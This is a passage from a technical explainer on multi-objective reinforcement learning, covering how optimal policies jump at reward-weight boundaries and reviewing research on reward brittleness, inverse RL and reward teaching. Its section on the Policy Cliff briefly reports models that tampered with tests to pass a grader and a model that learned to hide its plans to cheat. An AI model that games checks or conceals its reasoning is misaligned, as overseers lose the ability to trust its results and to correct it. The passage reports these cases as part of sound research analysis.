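A simpler option is to add a feature that records whether a crossing damages the lawn, which only A does. With a weight of 1 on steps, 0.25 on grass and 1 on damage, the total penalties are 6 for A, 6.25 for B, 9 for C and 5.75 for D. This reward is still linear, so the usual algorithms work if the state records how much grass the robot has crossed so far.

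Alternatively, the designer can keep the features and combine them differently. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each feature, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result. The best possible values here are 4 steps and 0 grass. With a weight of 3 on extra steps and 1 on grass, the scores are 4 for A, 6 for B, 15 for C and 3 for D, so D has the lowest score and is best. Roijers and colleagues note that every policy on the Pareto front is optimal under a function of this kind for some weights. But if the robot may randomise and the score applies to its average counts, taking A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise scores 2.8 and beats D again.

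The drawback is that standard algorithms rely on splitting the objective into rewards for single steps, which is possible for a sum but not for a largest value. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the Chebyshev version typically ended with three of the ten treasures, only one more than the linear version. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses a learning method that also gives the neural network the reward collected so far, so it can learn policies in the dented part of the front.

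Röpke and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly searches for a policy that is strictly better than a given point on every feature, without combining the features. In the park, once it has found A, B and C, it would search for a route with fewer than 6 steps and fewer than 4 cells of grass, and D is the only such route. Further searches on either side of D would find nothing, which proves that the list is complete. The number of searches can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits problems with only a few features.

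## What jumps and what stays continuous at a boundary

Suppose the park's designers gradually raise r, the weight on grass, and the robot always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The robot takes A until r passes 2/3, then B until r passes 3, and C after that.

| r | Route | Steps | Grass cells | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A | 4 | 4 | 6.40 |
| 0.66 | A | 4 | 4 | 6.64 |
| 0.67 | B | 6 | 1 | 6.67 |
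| 0.70 | B | 6 | 1 | 6.70 |
| 2.99 | B | 6 | 1 | 8.99 |
| 3.01 | C | 9 | 0 | 9.00 |

When r rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the cost of the best route rises by only 0.03, but the robot walks two more steps and crosses one cell of grass instead of four. At exactly r = 2/3, both routes cost 6⅔.

### The best return as a maximum of linear functions

Each policy's return, w · μ(p), is a linear function of the weights, and the best achievable return at w is the largest of these functions:

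V(w) = max over deterministic policies p of w · μ(p)

In the park, with a weight of 1 on steps, V is the largest of −4 − 4r, −6 − r and −9. Route D's −5 − 3r is never the largest. Inside a region a single policy is best and V is that policy's linear function, so V is piecewise linear, with one piece per region.

V is also continuous. If the weights move by a distance δ, each policy's return changes by at most δ times the length of its feature counts. V is the largest of these returns, so it can't change by more than the return that changes most. In the park, raising r by 0.01 changes the cost of any route by at most 0.04, so the lowest cost also changes by at most 0.04, whether or not r crosses a boundary.

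To see that V is convex, take two weight vectors and the point halfway between them, and let p be the best policy at the halfway point. Its return there is the average of its returns at the two ends, and at neither end can it beat the best policy. So V at the halfway point is at most the average of V at the ends. (Costs have the opposite sign, so the graph of the lowest cost is concave.)

Inside a region, raising the weight on one feature raises V at a rate equal to that feature's count under the best policy. In the park, the lowest cost rises by 4 per unit of r while the robot takes A, by 1 while it takes B, and not at all while it takes C, because the routes cross 4, 1 and 0 grass cells. When the feature counts jump at a boundary, V therefore has only a kink there. On a plot against r, the total reward bends slightly at 2/3, while the amount of trampled grass drops by three quarters.

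The jump also has a direction. Let p be best for weights w, and let q be best for weights w′. Then w · μ(p) ≥ w · μ(q) and w′ · μ(q) ≥ w′ · μ(p), and adding the two inequalities gives

(w′ − w) · (μ(q) − μ(p)) ≥ 0.

If w′ differs from w only in a higher weight on one feature, the count of that feature can't go down. A higher r therefore never makes the robot cross more grass. The inequality doesn't guarantee this for features whose weights stay the same. If the designers also recorded how close the robot passes to the benches and kept the weight on that distance fixed, raising r could send the robot nearer to the benches or further away.

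The tie at a boundary also doesn't limit the size of the jump in counts, because it only requires the jump to be at right angles to the weights. For A and B, the difference in counts is (−2, 3), and its dot product with the weights at w = (1, 2/3) is −2 + 2 = 0. In a park where B took 20 extra steps to avoid 30 cells of grass, the tie would come at the same r, but the jump would be ten times as large.

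### Neighbouring regions and single states

Crossing a boundary can change every feature count, but it usually changes the policy's action in only one state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove this for almost all discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, assuming the process has a positive probability of starting in each state. Their theorem is about edges of the polytope of feature counts, but it also applies to neighbouring regions, because two regions share a whole side exactly when an edge joins the corresponding corners of the polytope.

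The optimal policy normally changes in only one state at a boundary. If p and q are the best policies on the two sides, both are optimal for any weight vector w on the boundary. Since the process can start anywhere, both are optimal from every state, so wherever they choose different actions, those actions are equally good for w. If p and q differ in two states, there must be a tie in each. With two features, each tie fixes the direction of w, so both can hold only if the two directions happen to coincide. With more features, two unrelated ties hold together only along an edge of the region, never over a whole side.

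Li and colleagues' own proof uses policies that randomise between p and q in each state. If p and q are neighbours, these mixtures must trace out the straight edge between the two corners. The mixtures form a straight line when p and q differ in one state. For almost all problems, they form a curve when p and q differ in more than one state, so no edge can join the two corners.

Changing the action in one state can change the agent's whole path from there. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, the policy that avoids the grey cell stops being optimal where the grey weight is 2.539 times the white weight. At that boundary, only the action in the top right cell changes, from down to left. The path from that cell shortens from five white cells to two white cells and a grey one, and its discounted counts go from about 4.10 white and 0 grey to 1.81 white and 0.9 grey. The policy still goes left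 in the bottom right cell, but an agent that starts in the top right no longer gets there.

The size of the jump has a simple formula. If q copies p everywhere except in state s, where it takes action b, then

μ(q) − μ(p) = N × (μₚ(s, b) − μₚ(s, p(s))),

where μₚ(s, b) again stands for the counts from taking b once in s and following p afterwards, and N is the expected discounted number of visits to s under q. In the grid N is 1 for an agent that starts in the top right cell, because it leaves and never comes back. An agent that keeps returning to s takes the new action every time. With γ = 0.99, N can be as high as 100, and a small difference per visit then adds up to a large one.

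In Li and colleagues' theorem, "almost all" means that if every transition probability and every feature value were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. But designers often repeat numbers on purpose. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a grid where every white cell has the same feature value and every move succeeds.

The six-cell grid is an exception at its other boundary, where the best action changes in two cells at once. With the weight on grey fixed at −1, this boundary is where the weight on white crosses zero. The two cells are the grey one and the bottom left one, both next to the terminal cell. When the weight on white is just below zero, an agent in either cell enters the terminal cell immediately to avoid any more white cells. When it is just above zero, the agent turns away, because it can collect reward by pacing between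 white cells for ever. Both changes happen at the same weight because both decisions depend on the sign of the weight on white.

Luo and Pappas prove a matching result for processes judged by their long-run average cost. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a process that ends up in a single group of states under every policy, wherever it starts. Their proof counts conditions. With n states and m actions, a policy's long-run frequencies are a list of nm numbers. The numbers add up to 1, the flow into each state equals the flow out, and none is negative. Two corners of the polytope of frequencies are neighbours when nm − 1 independent conditions hold with equality at both. Two deterministic policies that differ in k states share only nm − k such conditions, so neighbours have k = 1. (States that neither policy keeps visiting don't count.)

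This argument holds without exception for frequencies. Luo and Pappas also state the result for the polytope of achievable costs, which corresponds to the feature counts here, and that version has exceptions. Suppose the robot crosses the park every morning and comes back every evening, with the same four routes in both directions. It then has a choice in two states, and r = 2/3 is the threshold in both, so both routes change at once. The policy that takes A in the morning and B in the evening is a corner of the frequency polytope, but its feature counts are 5 steps and 2.5 cells per crossing, halfway between those of its two neighbours.

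If the grass were slightly taller in the evening, so that each cell counted as 1.01, the evening route would change at r ≈ 0.660 and the morning route at r ≈ 0.667. Each boundary would then involve one state, as the theorem for almost all problems implies. In practice, the designers would hardly notice that the two changes are 0.007 apart. Even when both routes change at exactly the same r, a chain of one-state changes connects the policies on either side, and every policy in the chain is optimal at the boundary. An algorithm can therefore move from region to region by testing single changes.

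Changing the action in one state is sometimes a small adjustment. In Luo and Pappas's numerical example, a sensor tracks a pendubot, a robot arm built like a double pendulum, and sends reports over a channel that delivers 30% of them. The state is the time since the last delivery. For any cost per transmission, the best policy waits until that time reaches a threshold, then transmits at every step until a report gets through. The same threshold is best for every cost between 108.7 and 178.1. At either end of that interval, the threshold moves by one step, which changes the action in only one state.

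### The Policy Cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the same contrast when any entry in the table of rewards can change, not only the weights on a few features. Xu is interested in language models, which developers often train on rewards computed by another neural network. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

The optimal action value of a in s is the return from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Xu shows that if no reward changes by more than δ, then no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), and calls this a standard result. To prove it, let D be the largest change in any optimal action value. Each such value is one reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. The reward changes by at most δ and the second term by at most γD, so D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges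 to D ≤ δ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The bound is exact when every reward in an endless process rises by δ.

So if the best action in a state leads the next best by more than 2δ/(1 − γ), it stays best. Xu proves a more general version that also covers continuous actions. If every state has a single best action under a given reward and under all rewards close to it, the best policy varies continuously near that reward. With finitely many actions, this means the policy doesn't change at all near that reward.

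At a tie the best policy can jump, and Xu's proof of this works backwards from the action values. Take a reward for which actions a₁ and a₂ are equally good in some state, and suppose that the agent's program picks a₁. Raise the optimal action value of a₂ in that state by a small ε and leave the other tied actions as they are. Every table of action values Q is the optimal table for exactly one reward, namely

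R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over next states, of the largest Q there).

The reward computed from the altered table differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ) in any entry, and a₂ is strictly best under it for every ε > 0. So the agent can take a₂ under rewards arbitrarily close to the original, even though it takes a₁ under the original. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, changes of less than 0.002 are enough to switch the action.

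Breaking ties at random doesn't remove the jump. If the agent chooses evenly among m tied actions, even a tiny change in the weights that favours one of them raises its probability from 1/m to 1. Xu measures this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and finds that it equals (m − 1)/m. The distance is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

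Xu also proves that a small change in the reward can remove actions from the set of best ones but cannot add an action that was clearly worse. Near r = 2/3, for example, the robot may switch between A and B but won't take C. Just past the boundary, the old route is therefore still almost as good as the new one under the designers' weights, though the difference may be larger under other weights.

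The proof requires being able to change the reward of one action in one state, which a short weight vector doesn't allow. Routes B and E pass the pond on different sides and tie whatever r is. If the designers add a feature for the side of the pond, the old reward has a weight of exactly zero on that feature, which puts it on a boundary. A weight of 0.001 sends the robot to one side every time, and a weight of −0.001 sends it to the other.

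Xu argues that this situation is common in language models. When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a huge number of texts earn the same reward, and any term added to the reward breaks ties among them. The answer's length, format and tone are all features with zero weight until someone adds them to the reward.

#### What the experiments show

Xu tested the idea on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large model that handles both images and text. There were three kinds of training prompt (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored each kind. Xu trained three models:

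| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | Original | Full set |
| Model-2 | Slightly modified for safety, otherwise as in Model-1 | Same as Model-1 |
| Model-3 | Same as Model-1 | About 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found those 200 prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu compared the models on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. Model-2 and Model-3 performed very differently from Model-1, and Xu takes this as strong evidence that the map from rewards to policies is brittle.

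The evidence is weaker than that. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but gives no size for it, so it is hard to say how surprising the result is. Xu also reports no repeat runs, despite noting elsewhere that training is noisy and that two runs often end in different places. Without a second Model-1, trained on the same rewards with a different random seed, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the modified reward and how much from ordinary variation between runs. The second comparison, between Model-1 and Model-3, changes the data and not the reward, so Xu has to assume that the data affect how the model weighs its rewards.

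Most of the other evidence comes from Xu's reinterpretation of other groups' published results. When OpenAI trained its o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that only checked whether the tests passed, attempts to cheat by tampering with the tests reached nearly 80%. With a grader that penalised tampering, the models did not learn to cheat. Fu and colleagues trained several Qwen models to solve problems by reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share that met all the user's constraints fell from 15.95% to 10.48%.

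Xu explains these cases by saying that the reward left something out, and a proposition in the paper supports this. Suppose a policy is optimal for the incomplete reward, but in some state it reaches, another action is equally good under that reward and would earn more of the missing part. The policy is then strictly worse than the best one under the full reward. This is convincing, but it doesn't involve a boundary or a small change in the reward. Replacing a grader that ignores tampering with one that punishes it is a large change to the reward, and behaviour would also change a lot if it varied continuously with the reward.

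Aggarwal and Welleck's length penalty looks closer to a real tie-break. They rewarded a model for correct answers and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which its reasoning missed a requested length. The model learned to control its length without losing accuracy. But because the penalty applies to each token, missing by 500 tokens subtracts 0.15, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

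Xu acknowledges that the size of the change is unknown in an experiment where OpenAI penalised visible plans to cheat and the model learned to hide them. Xu also calls another group's results on mixing training data suggestive but says they don't strictly prove the theory, and adds in an appendix that the framework still lacks systematic empirical validation. The theorems about optimal policies don't depend on this evidence. A direct test of how they apply to language models would be to change one reward weight in small steps, train several models at each step, and check whether behaviour changes at a threshold by more than it varies between identical runs.

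### When behaviour changes gradually

A robot that randomises according to cost has no threshold. Suppose it chooses between A and B so that the odds of B are exp(b(3r − 2)), where 3r − 2 is the cost of A minus the cost of B and b sets how strongly the robot responds to that difference. This is called a Boltzmann or softmax policy. The chance of B is 50% at r = 2/3, 5% when b(3r − 2) = −2.94, and 95% when b(3r − 2) = +2.94. It therefore goes from 5% to 95% over a width of about 1.96/b in r.

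| b | r at which B has a 5% chance | r at which B has a 95% chance | Share of route D at r = 2/3, if all four routes are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | 1.65 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.657 | 0.676 | Practically zero |

With b = 100, the change looks like a sudden jump if you adjust r in steps of 0.05. With b = 1, the robot sometimes takes the longer way round even when its reward for trampling grass is positive. Where A and B tie, it also takes D on a quarter of its crossings. D is never optimal, but its total reward there is lower than that of A and B by only a third of the penalty for one step. A robot that a gardener sees taking D could therefore have a linear reward and be choosing its route at random.

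The same policy is exactly optimal for a slightly different objective. Entropy regularisation adds to the reward a bonus of α times the entropy of the agent's choice, a number that is zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. If the robot takes B with probability x, it maximises

x(3r − 2) − α(x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3r − 2)/α, which is the Boltzmann rule with b = 1/α. The best value of this objective is a smooth function of r.

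Xu proves more generally that if no reward changes by more than δ, the regularised policy's choice probabilities in any state change by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)) in total variation distance. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 50, so reward changes of 0.001 shift the choice probabilities by at most 5 percentage points. With α = 0.001, the factor is 5,000, and the bound allows the same reward changes to shift the probabilities completely. The policy is continuous for every positive α, but when α is small it can change so steeply that the continuity makes no practical difference.

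The training settings in Xu's experiment include a penalty, with a starting coefficient of 0.001, of the kind that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. Such a penalty smooths the best policy as the entropy bonus does, except that the policy leans towards the starting model instead of towards an even choice. If the penalty worked as intended, the best policy for Xu's objective had no discontinuity, and the large gaps between the models must have come from a steep slope, noise in training, or both.

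Xu notes that smoothing loses some reward, because the policy sometimes takes actions that are not the best. For a single choice among m actions, the loss is at most α ln m, since the policy could always have given up the bonus and taken the best action. In the park example, this limit is about 1.39α. A robot with a large α avoids sudden changes in behaviour, but its choices vary from day to day, and it sometimes crosses the lawn even when the gardener strongly objects.

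Averages can also hide flips. Suppose the robot always takes the optimal route, but a faulty setting makes r vary from day to day. The share of days on which it takes B then rises gradually as the designers raise the average r, and for one particular spread of daily values the curve matches the Boltzmann one exactly. In that case, someone with only the monthly totals can't tell this robot from the Boltzmann robot.

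When actions are continuous, behaviour can change smoothly without any randomness. Suppose the robot chooses its distance x from a flower bed, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a penalty of x² for the detour and r(1 − x)² for crowding the flowers. The best choice is x = r/(1 + r), which moves smoothly from 0 towards 1 as r grows. The feature counts (−x², −(1 − x)²) lie on a curve without corners, so each x strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal for exactly one r.

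If the robot could choose only x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, its best x would again jump, at r = 1/7, 0.6, 5/3 and 7. Each jump would be a quarter of the full range. A finer set of choices would give smaller and more frequent jumps, so a finite problem can look smooth when its neighbouring policies are close together, as with the sensor that waits one step longer.

But continuous actions don't guarantee that the best choice changes continuously with r. If the costs are x and r(1 − x), without the squares, the best choice is x = 0 for every r below 1 and x = 1 for every r above 1. The counts now lie on a straight line, and at r = 1 every x is equally good. Xu's condition for continuity is that there is a single best action throughout a neighbourhood. The squared costs meet this condition when r is positive, but the unsquared costs fail it at r = 1.

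## Why reading the weights does not show how close a flip is

A gardener who knows that the robot's weights are 1 on steps and 0.7 on grass can't tell from those two numbers that lowering the grass weight by 0.04 would send the robot across the lawn. That depends on which routes the park offers.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

Suppose p is optimal for the weight vector w, and q is a policy with different feature counts. Write d for the difference in counts, μ(p) − μ(q), and ‖d‖ for its length. The lead of p over q is w · d, and the two policies tie where this lead is zero. The shortest way from w to a tie is to move in the direction opposite to d. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the lead by ‖d‖, so the lead disappears after a distance of w · d / ‖d‖. The margin is the smallest of these distances:

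margin of w = min over q of w · (μ(p) − μ(q)) / ‖μ(p) − μ(q)‖

Doubling the weights doubles this distance without changing the behaviour, so it is often clearer to give an angle. The margin divided by the length of w is the sine of the angle between w and the nearest boundary. For the weights (1, 0.7), where B is optimal, the numbers are:

| Competitor | Counts of B minus counts of competitor | Lead of B | Length of difference | Distance | Angle |
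|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 3) | 0.1 | 3.61 | 0.028 | 1.3° |
| D | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 2.24 | 0.179 | 8.4° |
| C | (3, −1) | 2.3 | 3.16 | 0.727 | 36.6° |

The margin is therefore 0.028, or 1.3 degrees. The nearest tie is at about (1.015, 0.677), where the ratio of the weights is 2/3. If only the weight on grass changes, it has to fall by 0.033 to reach a tie. Sensitivity analysis usually gives ranges of this kind, for one weight at a time.

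Route D is in the table although it has no region. Where B and D tie, A is already better than both, so including D can't lower the minimum. We can therefore apply the formula to every deterministic policy with different counts without first checking which regions touch.

The lead alone is a poor guide to the margin. In the larger park from the last section, where B takes 20 extra steps to avoid 30 cells of grass, B leads A by 1 at the same weights, which is ten times its lead here. The vector of differences in counts is also ten times as long, so the angle is still 1.3 degrees.

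The angle also depends on the units of the features. If the designers counted grass in tenths of a cell, the weight on grass would be 0.07, the boundary would be at 0.067, and the angle would shrink to 0.2 degrees. The robot would behave as before, and the weight on grass would still have to fall by about 5% to change its route. Angles are comparable only between environments whose features are measured in the same units.

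### The same weights in another park

Suppose the designers keep the robot's weights at 1 and 0.7 but move it to a second park with two routes. One takes 4 steps and crosses 4 cells of grass, and the other takes 5 steps and crosses none. The total penalties are 4 + 4r and 5, so the threshold is r = 0.25. At r = 0.7, the robot takes the clean route with a lead of 1.8. The difference in counts is (−1, 4), so the margin is 0.44, or 21 degrees. That angle is sixteen times the one in the first park, although the weights are the same.

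A small change to a single park can matter just as much. If a fallen branch adds one step to route B in the first park, B costs 7.7 at r = 0.7 and A costs 6.8, so the robot now switches to the route over the lawn, although the weights are the same. The boundary of A's region is now at r = 1, 10 degrees away from the weights.

The margin can depend on where the agent starts. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid, suppose the weights are −1 for white cells and −2 for the grey cell. From the top right cell, the best path changes where the grey weight is 2.539 times the white weight, 5.1 degrees away. For an agent that always starts in the bottom right cell, the nearest boundary is where the two weights are equal, 18.4 degrees away.

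### Weights that look alike and weights that look different

These are four possible weight vectors for the robot in the first park:

| Weights (steps, grass) | Larger weight | Route | Angle to the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | Steps | A | 60.3° |
| (1, 0.65) | Steps | A | 0.7° |
| (1, 0.7) | Steps | B | 1.3° |
| (1, 2.9) | Grass | B | 0.6° |

The second and third rows give different routes, although their weights are only 2 degrees apart and have the same signs and the same order. The third and fourth rows both give route B, although their weights are 36 degrees apart and grass matters less than a step in one and almost three times as much as a step in the other. The robot in the first row is rewarded for crossing grass, and it takes the same route as one with a penalty of 0.65 per grass cell.

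The weight on grass changes sign at r = 0, inside A's region, and overtakes the weight on steps at r = 1, inside B's region, so neither change affects the route. But in the six-cell grid, the agent starts pacing forever as soon as the weight on white cells becomes positive. Whether a change of sign or order is also a flip depends on the environment.

### What further environments add

A gardener who has seen the robot take B in the first park knows that r is between 2/3 and 3. Seeing it take the clean route in the second park adds nothing, because that only requires r to be at least 0.25. Suppose a third park has one route with 4 steps and 2 cells of grass, and another with 7 steps and no grass. The two routes are equally good at r = 1.5. The robot's r is 0.7, so it crosses the grass, and the gardener who sees this can narrow the range to between 2/3 and 1.5.

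Each new environment restricts the possible weights to its own cone, so only the overlap of the cones remains. This helps someone who wants to learn the weights, but a robot that works in several parks has only the smallest of its margins in the separate parks for behaving the same in all of them. No weight vector has a positive margin in every possible park. For r = 0.7, a park with one route of 4 steps and 10 grass cells and another of 11 steps and no grass gives an exact tie, because 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.

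#### Rewards that agree in every task

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study how much an observer can learn about a reward when every possible task is available. They split the reward into θ, which a person brings to every task, and R, which is known and specific to the task. For a self-driving car, R might reward successful parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers. Two versions of θ are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same optimal policies for every R, every starting distribution and every set of transition probabilities. They prove that this happens only if the two versions differ by the same constant in every state.

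Any other difference changes the optimal behaviour in some task. Suppose a step in state x is worth 0.5 more than a step in state y under one version, and 0.3 more under the other. If the agent chooses once between staying in x forever and staying in y forever, and the task adds a reward of 0.4 for each step in y, then x is the better choice under the first version and y is better under the second.

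The known task reward also fixes the scale of θ. Without it, doubling θ would not change any choice in any environment. The constant has no effect on choices only because these processes, unlike the routes across the park, never end.

A learner that can design the tasks needs very few of them. In Amin and colleagues' algorithm, the person demonstrating can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known reward to each state and watches what the person does there. If the person stays, the unknown reward is at least the negative of the known one, and if the person leaves, it is at most the negative of the known one. Each task can halve the remaining range for every state at once. If all the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

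Robots can rarely choose their own tasks, so Amin and colleagues also consider a setting where someone else chooses them, possibly a hostile opponent. In this setting, the person gives a demonstration only after the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy's value is more than ε below the best policy's. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around all the weights still possible and acts as if the weights at its centre were the true ones. After each mistake, the demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a new one around the rest. With d features, the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old, or about 0.96 times for ten features. The learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes in total, no matter how many tasks there are or how many states each has.

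This bound limits the mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds the weights. If all the tasks are alike, it learns nothing after the first demonstration and doesn't need to. A robot could work for years in parks like the second one without anyone finding out whether its r is 0.65 or 0.7. The difference would matter only when it started working in a park like the first one.

#### Teaching across several environments

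*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback from one environment, however much there is, can leave the reward weights ambiguous. For example, if every route through a park crosses exactly two cells of grass, the count differences on grass are all zero, so no comparison between routes depends on the weight of grass. The general proof adds to the true weights a vector at right angles to every count difference in the first environment, which leaves every comparison there unchanged. If a second environment has a count difference that is not a linear combination of those in the first, a suitable vector of this kind, if long enough, reverses a comparison in the second.

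The theorem does not apply to the four-route park, because the park has only two features and its count differences point in two independent directions. Even so, watching the robot take B leaves a range of possible values for r. Larian and colleagues rely on examples to study this more ordinary ambiguity. They generated 200 random two-by-three grids, each with one to five grey cells and a randomly placed end cell, and computed the weights consistent with all the optimal behaviour in each grid. Some grids left only a thin wedge of weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

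Their experiment used simulated teachers and learners in two settings. The first was 50 six-by-six grids with the same weights but different layouts and transitions. The second was 50 mazes with lava, where the true weights were −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it and −0.05 for each step. In each setting, they held back 10 of the 50 environments to test the learned reward and repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds.

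The teacher, which knows the true weights, repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities, until the chosen environments provide every inequality available in the training set. It then picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The baseline gives the same number of pieces of feedback, drawn evenly at random across the environments. The feedback is one of four kinds: a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction of a path, or an emergency stop. Each kind reduces to inequalities of the form used for regions.

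On the grids that the learner had never seen, the chosen feedback led to zero regret (the return lost against the best policy) for all four kinds, and random feedback led to substantially more. In the lava mazes, regret was near zero with chosen feedback, and some regret remained with random feedback. The average numbers of environments used were:

| Feedback | Grids, chosen | Grids, random | Lava, chosen | Lava, random |
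|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The experiment shows that careful choice helps, but it can't separate the choice of environments from the choice of feedback inside them. Larian and colleagues also take the results as support for teaching in several environments. However, both methods did that, and the random one used more environments and did worse. No teacher in the experiment used the whole budget in one environment. The result for emergency stops is also less clean than the others, because in a separate check over all 50 lava mazes, emergency stops left a mean regret of 0.188, against zero for the other three kinds of feedback.

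The type of feedback matters because a comparison can involve two routes that the robot would never take. At r = 0.7, the robot ranks A above D, which requires r to be at most 1. By asking about every pair of routes in the first park, a gardener could lower the upper limit on r from 3 to 1, with the lower limit still at 2/3, without using another park. Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region of the four kinds, provided the environment has some such ranking that the other kinds leave open. With only a few pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow the region more, since each one rules out many alternatives. In one small grid, comparisons came close to demonstrations only after about 15 questions.

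### How near a boundary typical weights lie

The examples so far use weights chosen to make a point. Smoothed analysis is a way to study typical cases by adding a little random noise to any input and working out what then holds with high probability. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice even though it is very slow on specially built examples.

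In *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games*, Loff and Skomra (2024) apply it to decision problems in which the result of every move is certain. Their simplest case is a network of n states joined by m one-way moves, each with its own cost. The agent keeps moving forever and looks for the cycle with the lowest average cost per move. The costs are random and independent, and none has a probability density above φ. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/φ to any fixed costs meets this condition.

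They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, all the costs can change at once by up to 1/(3n²mφ) without changing the best cycle. The argument has four steps:

1. Fix every cost except one. There is a threshold for the remaining cost above which some best cycle avoids that move. The threshold depends only on the other costs.
2. The remaining cost is independent of its threshold, so the chance that it lies within α above it is at most αφ. The chance that this happens for any of the m moves is at most αmφ, which equals 1/n if α = 1/(nmφ).
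3. Suppose it happens for none of them. Any other cycle uses some move that the best cycle avoids. Lowering the cost of that move by α still leaves the best cycle best. A cycle has at most n moves, so the other cycle's average must have been worse by at least α/n.
4. If every cost changes by at most α/(3n), every average changes by at most the same amount, which is too little to close a gap of α/n.

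For 10 states, 40 moves and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the guaranteed distance to a flip is about 0.000008, with a probability of at least 90%. The real distance may be much larger, because each step of the proof assumes the worst case. But the theorem only rules out margins that shrink exponentially as the problem grows. That is enough for Loff and Skomra's purpose, because an algorithm can then round the costs to a moderate number of digits and still find the best policy, but it doesn't show that a typical problem has a large margin.

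Loff and Skomra extend the result to games in which an opponent controls some of the states, with a distance of 1/(4n(2n+1)mφ). Games are harder because the best choices can change more often. With one player, the lowest average cost has at most n bends as one cost varies, but they describe a game in which the number of bends grows exponentially with the number of states. Their theorem for games covers a special class of optimal strategies, and they leave open whether the others are equally stable.

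The noise in these theorems differs from noise in feature weights because Loff and Skomra perturb every cost separately, while a change in r changes the cost of every grass cell by the same amount. Independent noise on every move would almost certainly break the tie between routes B and E, which pass the pond on different sides, but noise in the weights on steps and grass never does.

Part of the argument does carry over to a single random weight. If r has a density of at most φ and the environment has K boundaries, the chance that r lies within α of a boundary is at most 2αφK. The first park has two boundaries for positive r, at 2/3 and 3. If r is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 5, the chance that it lands within 0.05 of either one is 4%. Even this estimate requires knowing K, which depends on the environment.

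Designers tend to pick round numbers as weights, and in an undiscounted problem that counts whole steps and cells, every threshold is a ratio of whole numbers. Choosing r = 3 for the first park, or r = 1 after the branch fell, would put the weights exactly on a boundary. Hand-picked weights may produce ties more often than the theory of random noise suggests.

### What people predict from weights and demonstrations

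Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, argue that checking whether a written reward is correct is as hard as designing it. To measure how well people understand a reward, Sanneman and Shah proposed testing their knowledge of it separately from their ability to use it. In the knowledge tests, people describe how a robot decides, or pick the relevant features from a list and weight them. Their answers are scored by how closely the features and the order of each pair of weights match the true reward. In the tests of use, people choose the best of several paths or draw the best path themselves.

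In the park, a person who says that steps and grass both matter and that steps matter more gets full marks for r = 0.65 and for r = 0.7. The score can't show whether they know which path the robot will take. The drawing test is also lenient near a boundary, because it scores a path by the share of the reward it loses. Someone who draws A when r is 0.7 loses 0.1 out of 6.7, so the wrong route would still score about 98%. Only the choice between paths, which is marked right or wrong, would count this as an error.

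Sanneman and Shah expected that showing the features and weights would work best for simple problems and that showing behaviour would work best for complex ones. Their experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), varied the number of features. More features meant a higher workload and worse understanding. But showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which doesn't fit what they expected for complex problems. Combining features into broader ones was the next most effective method, and it lowered the workload when rewards were complex. These results support publishing the weights, but they don't show that readers could use the weights to find a boundary. Part of the test asked for the weights, which favours people who have just seen them.

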